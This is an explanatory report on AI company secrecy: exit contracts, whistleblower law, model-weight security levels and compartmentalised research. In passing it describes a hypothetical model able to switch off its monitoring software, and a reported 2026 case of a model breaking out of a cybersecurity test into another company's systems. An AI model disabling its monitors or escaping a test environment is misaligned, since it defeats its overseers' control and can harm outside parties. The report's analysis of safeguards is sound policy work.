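After closing a former employee's accounts, a company depends mostly on contracts to keep the person quiet. In May 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had used its exit contracts to forbid criticism of the company as well as disclosure of its secrets. OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions within a week, a rare case of a leak making an AI company less secretive. The episode also started an argument, which lawmakers have only partly settled, about when employees may reveal confidential information to warn of a danger.

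### What departing staff signed

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), it barred them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

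Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit contract when he resigned in April 2024. In a statement that Zvi reproduced, he said it was clear from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his equity in 60 days. The stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

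Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects information, a non-disparagement clause can forbid true statements based on public facts. OpenAI's clause therefore did little to secure its models or methods and mainly protected its reputation. Employers often offer extra severance pay for such promises, and employees can decide whether the offer is fair. OpenAI instead threatened to take back what people had already earned. According to Business Insider, employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

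On 18 May Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. His message leaked too, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

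Four days after Altman's post, Vox published leaked OpenAI documents. They included April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these papers, which gave that company sweeping power over former employees' stakes. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that he had known about the policy. But a chief executive may sign such papers without reading every clause, so the signature is better evidence that he was responsible for the policy than that he knew about it.

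### The reversal and its limits

The next day, 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing clauses unless they were mutual. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

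OpenAI did not say that the leak caused the change, and Altman had said that staff were already rewriting the exit papers. But new papers would not have freed people who had signed the old ones, and OpenAI wrote to release those people only after the documents came out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) connected the release to concerns that employees raised after the first Vox article. Kokotajlo thought the company had "only course-corrected under public pressure". The leak is therefore a reported cause of the release. The evidence for this link is stronger than for most restrictions that have followed leaks, because within days OpenAI withdrew the very terms Vox had published.

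Some former employees were unsure how freely they could speak. Several of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released the person from the clause. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, noticed that his release did not cover the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he asked the company for permission before mentioning the agreement. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone else, but the exception for mutual promises applied to Ilya Sutskever and probably some of Anthropic's leaders, who had more information to disclose than most former employees.

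OpenAI also kept some financial power over former staff, because its shares did not trade publicly and current and former employees could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Zvi. OpenAI said its policy from then on was to offer everyone the same terms and that it did not expect to change this, but it did not quite promise to keep the policy.

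Confidentiality agreements also remained in force. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI testing organisation METR, considered them a bigger obstacle to criticism than the non-disparagement clause, because they cover anything a person saw at work. The reversal mainly freed people to give opinions and discuss public facts. In September 2026, for example, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI threatened human existence (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a general warning requires no confidential material, but evidence that a particular model failed a safety test usually does.

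The contracts may have made OpenAI's insider problem worse. In an internal Slack message that CNBC obtained, a resigning employee wrote that, after hearing the executives' explanations, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They all argued that companies know much more about the dangers of their systems than they have to tell governments, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from filling the gap. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

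1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Until an adequate anonymous process exists, staff remain free to go to the public.

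*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by the signatory Saunders, explained how the fourth principle might work. An employee reports a concern through the anonymous channel, and the company has 30 days to say how it will respond. If it says nothing, the employee may talk to a reporter but should reveal as little as possible. Someone who ignored a working channel and posted trade secrets on Twitter would have no protection.

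Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the signatories had made a serious mistake. He supported some protection for whistleblowers but said this policy would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", even though information from an AI laboratory could itself be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. He argued that laboratories already let their staff talk freely about the risk of disaster and asked only that they keep confidential information to themselves.

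In response to the point about meetings, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that colleagues had asked for her ethical views on planned launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her example was about objections raised inside the company, while Achiam was mostly worried about what people might publish afterwards.

Saunders proposed less than "carte blanche", but the letter left employees to judge whether the internal process had failed and how much information the public needed. Unlike the third principle, the fourth does not exclude trade secrets. It also contains a transitional rule that would have applied immediately at any company without a channel to all three recipients. Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He suggested that an employee who breaks confidentiality in an emergency should accept the consequences,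 though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue.

The signatories gave the public little evidence of specific dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, or the signatories may have had little to report. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about at the time and had signed to establish the principle.

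### The companies' own channels

In response, OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*) that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. A Google spokesman declined to comment on the letter. Later in 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies.

Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reports that it was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. In the October 2024 version of the policy, it promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It also said anyone who signed such a clause could reveal that it existed, which OpenAI's exit agreement had forbidden.

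These channels are useful to an employee who trusts the people receiving the reports. Saunders gave the example of a hotline answered by a single board member who can identify the caller and would rather avoid embarrassment. To prevent that, he wanted each concern to go simultaneously to all the directors, a regulator and an outside body with technical expertise. The companies have reason to hesitate over the outside body, since every additional recipient could leak a secret.

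### What the law covers

Whistleblower law in the United States is a collection of separate rules, most of them written for industries other than AI. The European Union has a general whistleblower law that now also applies to AI.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors and consultants | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
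| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the state's frontier AI rules | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
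| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | AI company employees; contractors too in a version attached to a defence bill | Violations of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses | Managers, federal agencies and Congress |

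Congress created the trade-secret immunity in 2016. It protects a person who makes a qualifying disclosure from lawsuits and criminal charges under trade-secret law. It does not stop the company from dismissing them, or excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from an employee they did not tell.

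An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct a report to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

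California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

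The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not see it. This gives employees in California part of what the Right to Warn signatories requested, but not the independent organisation they also wanted.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited California's AI law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace. The law's main weakness is that few people qualify for protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not qualify, because managing that kind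 of risk may not be part of their job. The law's own protections also do not mention contractors.

The EU's rules cover many more people. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a danger may therefore be breaking the law in Europe even if it breaks no law in most of the United States. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally violating it.

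### One concern, three recipients

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests new models for dangerous behaviour at a large AI company. She finds that one of them can switch off the software that monitors it, and her managers decide to release it anyway. She writes a two-page note about the danger. One paragraph explains how the monitoring works, which the company treats as a trade secret.

SB 53 probably protects her if she sends the note to California's Attorney General, because her job is to assess such risks. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. The company may not punish her for sending it or use a contract to stop her.

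A product engineer who found the same fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. SB 53 helps him by making a large developer liable for breaking its own published safety framework, so he can report a violation of law if the release contradicts that framework. This partly addresses a complaint by Jacob Hilton, another Right to Warn signatory, that employees had no one outside the company to tell when it broke its voluntary commitments.

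The paragraph about monitoring is riskier for both of them. Federal immunity applies only when the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 forbids retaliation but does not expressly grant immunity from trade-secret claims. She would be safer leaving the method out unless the official needs it to understand the danger. The SEC rule would protect a report to that agency only if securities law was involved, for example if the company had told investors that the model passed its safety tests.

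If she sends the same note to an outside evaluator, she loses nearly all of this protection. The evaluator is usually a private organisation, not a government official or a manager, and SB 53 does not list it as a recipient. Whether she may share the note depends on her duties and on the company's contract with the evaluator, and those terms can be unclear. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers said they had stayed within their jobs.

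Two days before those dismissals, leading AI companies signed a White House accord agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Even if binding, such a promise would let the evaluator see more but would not necessarily protect an employee who told it something the company had left out.

If she sends the note to a journalist, none of the American rules in the table protects her. The company could dismiss her, even though the journalist has a right to publish, and could sue her for breach of contract. A trade-secret claim would also be easier to bring because she made the secret public.

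An engineer in Dublin would have a better chance, provided she reasonably believed the release broke the AI Act. EU law protects her if she goes public after reporting the breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, normally three months. She can go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The protection can extend to trade secrets if she needed to reveal them to expose the breach. EU law would probably be little practical help to her colleague in San Francisco, whose dismissal would be a matter for American courts.

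The EU's conditions resemble the fourth Right to Warn principle, but a court can review whether the employee met them. Court review weakens Achiam's objection, because it shows that a right to go public need not leave the decision entirely to the employee. It also means that employees cannot be sure they are protected until after they have spoken. The directive requires a breach of EU law, while the Right to Warn letter covered any concern about risk.

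### Dangers that break no law

Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, pointed out that a right to report illegal activity doesn't help when unsafe conduct is legal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most US state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception. The federal law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees.

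Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. SB 53 would apply only if the employee did work the law covers and reasonably feared harm that met its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, which is far worse than an intrusion into another company's systems. The law lists escape from the developer's control as a kind of incident, but that risk must also meet the threshold.

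Whistleblower law is less likely to protect employees who report less extreme dangers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

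Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But concerns about child safety would rarely meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so an employee who raised them would usually have to prove retaliation without the benefit of this rule.

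The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect AI company employees nationwide who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board. Companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force disputes over retaliation into private arbitration. But the bill would not give employees a general right to take confidential documents to the press.

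In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues reported. The defence bill therefore looked like the more promising route, since Congress passes it almost every year.

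## 2024 to 2026: security standards for model weights and OpenAI's closed compartments

Whistleblower law affects what insiders may disclose, but companies also decide how much insiders can see and copy. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gave AI companies a scale for those decisions, and Anthropic's safety policy now refers to it. OpenAI's most visible change was a system of closed research compartments, which the Financial Times described in July 2025. OpenAI said it was not reacting to any specific incident, but people close to the company pointed to Chinese rivals as the reason, and some journalists suspected it was leaks.

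### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. Its report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and designed each security level (SL) to stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect insiders |
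|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened the weights; access only for relevant groups of staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for logging in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access; approval by two people; background checks; limits on how much data can leave |
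| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | No phones near the weights; data limits built into the hardware; integrity tests; closer monitoring of staff with direct access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in use by customers; supervision of everyone who enters |

The levels are cumulative. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 could therefore keep out most opportunistic hackers and still lose its weights to one employee. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal syndicates because RAND thinks stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

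The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk but agreed much less about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The scale summarizes informed opinion, and RAND did not measure whether companies that adopt the measures suffer fewer thefts.

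### Fewer people with access

Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A researcher can send the model text and get text back, or adjust its behaviour through a narrow software interface, without being able to copy them. At SL3, RAND would allow most staff only this kind of access. Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights would use either a server that releases very little data or a guarded room with no outside connections, where nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

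RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have access to such a server, 50 to the isolated room and 20 to the means of copying the weights. Nobody would have permanent access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be safe unless the company cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, which prevents one malicious engineer from adding a few lines that copy the weights. RAND warns that the rule is useless if the software lets someone skip the second approval. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval still fails when both people are helping with the theft or, as in the Northern Bank robbery, acting under threat.

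SL3 also calls for background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. Keeney and colleagues found that the share was about twice as high among saboteurs. The two studies probably did not count the same behaviour, but the difference suggests that colleagues' reports are less useful against thieves than against saboteurs.

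Some of the measures have little evidence behind them. RAND recommends planting fake copies of the weights that trigger an alarm when anyone opens them, but reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective. At SL4 it adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. It acknowledges that nobody is sure how well these tests predict misconduct, but thinks some of them deter it. Few of the measures would help against a corrupt executive, though SL4 does require instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

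### What the companies promise

In October 2024, Anthropic planned controls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the standard it later applied to its most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). They included several levels of clearance, compartments that also covered training techniques, and research tools that gave no direct access to weights. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic called its descriptions of these controls non-binding.

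Despite the similar name, ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May 2025, commits the company to controls against "basic insider risk". It does not cover state-compromised insiders, whom a government has recruited or coerced, or "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone with persistent access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Outside readers have disagreed about whether "insiders" includes staff at the cloud companies whose data centres Anthropic uses.

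Anthropic's exclusion of people who work for a foreign state is consistent with RAND's scale, which covers state operations at SL4 and SL5. But Anthropic also excluded ordinary employees with access to the weights, which is inconsistent with the scale because SL3 is largely meant to stop them. Before the change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it called the revision minor.

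Later that month, Anthropic put the standard into force when it released Claude Opus 4, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The timing suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the company narrowed the standard to what it could meet. A standard that a company can meet is more useful than one it can't, but customers and officials who saw "level 3" could easily have assumed that it covered a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights.

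Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". At that point, Anthropic also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

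Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers stopped to build protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument supports continuing to train models more than it supports postponing insider controls, because a company can introduce many of those controls without stopping its research. The most restrictive controls would slow research, however, and a company that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage.

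Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October, Anthropic (2026) set a target of 1 January 2027 for this monitoring and 1 July 2027 for a broad hardening of its internal systems. Anthropic also wrote in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The hardening could therefore come months after the models that most need it.

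These are goals, not hard commitments. The blogger Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy left "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about model release decisions, and questioned the use of "public goals" that were not commitments. Public dates still let outsiders notice when the company misses or moves one. For example, the roadmap records that in May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its work on isolated networks from May to September to spend the resources on general hardening.

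OpenAI's statement *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) describes simulated attacks on the company's systems, AI tools for detecting intruders, and a phishing campaign that could have turned employees into compromised insiders. It does not discuss employees who steal or leak.

The clearest way to compare the five companies is by their response to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to protect against insider threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains that requirement, and Meta refused to sign. The requirement leaves room for disagreement about which insiders a company must be able to stop.

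### Weight theft and vetting in practice

There is little public evidence of insiders stealing the weights of frontier models. RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked beyond recovery, and perhaps a second. The two were Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google did not involve weights.

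The small number of known cases could mean that companies protect weights well, or that they have missed thefts or kept them quiet. National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The documents Anthropic published in 2026 describe its plans and how it assesses risk, so they don't show which explanation is right either.

Some companies may not have met even RAND's second level, SL2, which forbids storing weights on laptops. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres.

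Anthropic's experiments with isolated networks are better evidence of progress. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be practical within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that by October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. An isolated network gives limited protection if an insider can carry a storage device into the room.

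OpenAI's staff vetting is harder to judge because the public accounts do not describe the checks or give the number of people they have stopped. By summer 2025 the company had introduced "enhanced vetting of staff", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises the Financial Times report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel in their top two levels, and think companies may need government help with some of these measures. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly requires employees to hand over their passports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

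A check before hiring would probably not have caught Ding, who joined Google three years before his first upload. Screening every six months might have, if it had covered his finances and outside work, though he lied when Google questioned him. Another advantage of such screening is that it examines employees' conduct rather than their origins. Design & Reuse reported concerns that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry. Treating all Chinese employees as suspects would also give the loyal ones a reason to leave.

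### A terabyte of weights and a short memo

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the company allows 10 gigabytes of data a day to leave the servers that hold them. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to get all the weights out.

The thief may not need the full file. A model often works well when its numbers are stored less precisely, which makes the file smaller, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file. On that assumption, the theft would take ten days.

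RAND's own example limits are far stricter than 10 gigabytes a day. The table shows how long a theft would take under each one, and how much of the allowance a 10-kilobyte memo (a few pages of plain text) would use.

| Limit | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes | Share of the allowance a 10-kilobyte memo uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days | A millionth of one day's |
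| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND, SL3) | About 285 years | About 29 years | A fortieth of one hour's |
| 5 per cent of the full weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | A five-millionth of one year's |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers (RAND, SL3), all working together | 20 months | 2 months | A hundred-thousandth of one person's monthly quota |

RAND's figures for SL3 are not entirely consistent. RAND suggests keeping the total data that leaves a server in a year below 1 per cent of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes in this example. But 50 researchers who each used a quota of 1 gigabyte a month would take out 600 gigabytes in a year. The quota works well against a single thief, who would need more than 80 years to take the whole file, but much less well against a group or an outsider who has taken over many accounts.

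Slowing a theft also helps the defender only if somebody notices it in time. Google discovered Ding's uploads nineteen months after the first one, so a limit that stretched a theft to 100 days would not have been enough without better monitoring. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it.

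Controls built for weights do little to stop leaks of memos or spoken remarks. No practical limit on outgoing data would stop the memo, which would be out in 90 seconds even at 400 kilobytes an hour. A memo would also normally be in the company's email or messaging system, where the limit on the weight servers does not apply. An employee could also photograph it, and someone who heard a chief executive speak can repeat the remarks from memory.

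They are also weak against the theft of algorithmic secrets, some of which take only a few sentences to explain. To protect those, a company has to control who learns them.

### OpenAI's closed compartments

By 2024, OpenAI was developing projects under a system called information tenting, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report that cited several unnamed people close to the company. Employees could learn about a project only after the company had cleared them for it, or "read them in". While OpenAI was developing o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, team members in shared offices could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been cleared.

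SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the other measures in the Financial Times report. OpenAI had isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. Its internal systems blocked internet connections by default, so staff needed approval to open one. Staff also had to scan a fingerprint to enter sensitive areas. The company had hired Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the data company Palantir, as its chief information security officer. It had also appointed the retired general Paul Nakasone to its board.

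Each measure addresses a different way of losing information. Blocking connections by default makes it harder to send out large files such as model weights. A fingerprint scan prevents employees from sharing badges, as Ding and a colleague did at Google. Tenting mainly protects algorithmic secrets and product plans, because people who have never heard of a method can't pass it on. None of these measures would stop an employee from telling a reporter what Sam Altman said to the whole company.

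Some work at OpenAI stayed open despite tenting. The engineer who published his recollections of the company that same month described busy Slack channels and engineers who could change teams overnight. Both accounts can be accurate if OpenAI put its most sensitive projects in compartments and left ordinary product work fairly open.

### DeepSeek, spies or leaks

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. It denied that it was responding to a specific incident. OpenAI's stated reason could explain almost any security measure at any time, and it doesn't account for the particular measures the company chose.

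Sources close to OpenAI said the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek has not commented. One person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

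Someone in a position to know named DeepSeek as a cause of the faster pace. It can't be the original cause of tenting, because OpenAI had already used tenting for o1 in 2024. Distillation requires only the answers a model gives its users, so neither fingerprint scans nor closed projects would have prevented it. OpenAI added other safeguards against distillation. DeepSeek's release may have convinced executives that Chinese rivals were closer than they had thought, which would make every other secret seem more valuable.

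Foreign espionage is also a reported cause, and it fits the measures better. In 2024, US authorities warned technology start-ups that foreign adversaries, including China, were trying harder to obtain their sensitive data. Spies seeking OpenAI's methods might recruit an employee, plant a job applicant or break into a computer, and tenting, vetting and offline systems make those attempts harder. The accounts of the Financial Times report do not identify any spy that OpenAI caught, so they are better evidence of the company's fears than of actual espionage against it.

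Some outlets inferred that leaks to the press had also played a part. In *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, Gülen (2025) wrote that frequent leaks of Altman's statements, along with competition for staff, suggested that OpenAI might also have internal weaknesses. City AM mentioned "whispers of internal leaks". Gülen gave no source for the connection, and City AM was speculating.

The inference about Altman's remarks is weak, because OpenAI restricted access to research projects, not to meetings where he spoke. Anthropic's plans are further evidence against it, since they suggest that a company can want compartments without leaks of its chief executive's remarks. Anthropic was already planning clearance levels and compartments in October 2024, months before either of the two known leaks of Dario Amodei's long messages to staff.

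If a leak did contribute to tenting, it was more likely the one behind the Q-Star reports of November 2023. Those reports revealed unreleased research, which tenting protects, and OpenAI had closed off a research project by the following year. This too is an inference, based on the timing and on the match between what leaked and what tenting protects. Competition for staff is a more plausible cause than either leak, because researchers who move to a rival take what they know with them, and compartments reduce how much they know.

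### What compartments protect, and what they cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentation the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. Because these secrets are scattered, a company can't protect them by securing a few files. With compartments, each secret exists in fewer places and fewer people know all of it. Compartments also leave fewer suspects after a theft and strengthen a trade-secret claim in court.

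Compartments also protect against carelessness. An employee who has never heard of a project can't mention it at a conference or a party, whereas training and confidentiality agreements depend on everyone remembering the rules. This is probably the best reason for a company to use compartments even if it trusts its staff completely.

OpenAI's compartments made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight", one person told the Financial Times, and "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that this had improved as OpenAI began to clear people for the particular things they needed. The early trouble may therefore have come from compartments that were too crude, in which case better-designed ones would hinder research less. Anthropic's tests of isolated networks may give a more precise estimate of how much such measures hinder research than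 one employee's impression.

RAND found the same worry among its experts. The most controversial measures in the upper security levels were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict to be sharper for methods than for weights. Protecting methods restricts what researchers may say to one another every day, whereas the rules for weights apply to the people who handle the files.

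Restricting access to weights can also hinder safety research. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and RAND notes that popular software for this work gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 would forbid. Anthropic says interpretability has become an important part of how it checks whether its models behave as intended. A company that restricted the weights to prevent theft before rebuilding its interpretability tools could make its model harder to examine. RAND thinks well-designed interfaces can considerably reduce this conflict between security and research, and Anthropic planned research tools of that kind in 2024.

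Compartments also affect who can object. An employee not cleared for a project is unlikely to notice that it skipped a safety test. Joshua Achiam had feared that a right to warn would shut safety researchers out of sensitive meetings. Tenting could also shut them out, simply because nobody had put them on the list.

Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to share risk reports on its models widely. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with very little removed. The company points out that readers of the full text can object if the public version leaves out something important. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that outside researchers would need, at least one external reviewer must also see a nearly complete copy.

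Each extra reader could leak the report. But the reports contain assessments of danger, which Anthropic can share widely without giving every reader the training methods or the weights. OpenAI could do something similar by clearing at least one safety reviewer for every compartment, which would add only a few people to each access list.

Companies can also protect weights more strictly than methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose the fourth level of security for its weights and the second for its algorithmic secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The company's researchers could still discuss most of their work freely, but very few people could copy a model. The company would have to accept that some of its methods will reach competitors, as they already do whenever a researcher changes jobs.

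## 2025 to 2026: leaked remarks by chief executives and what the companies did

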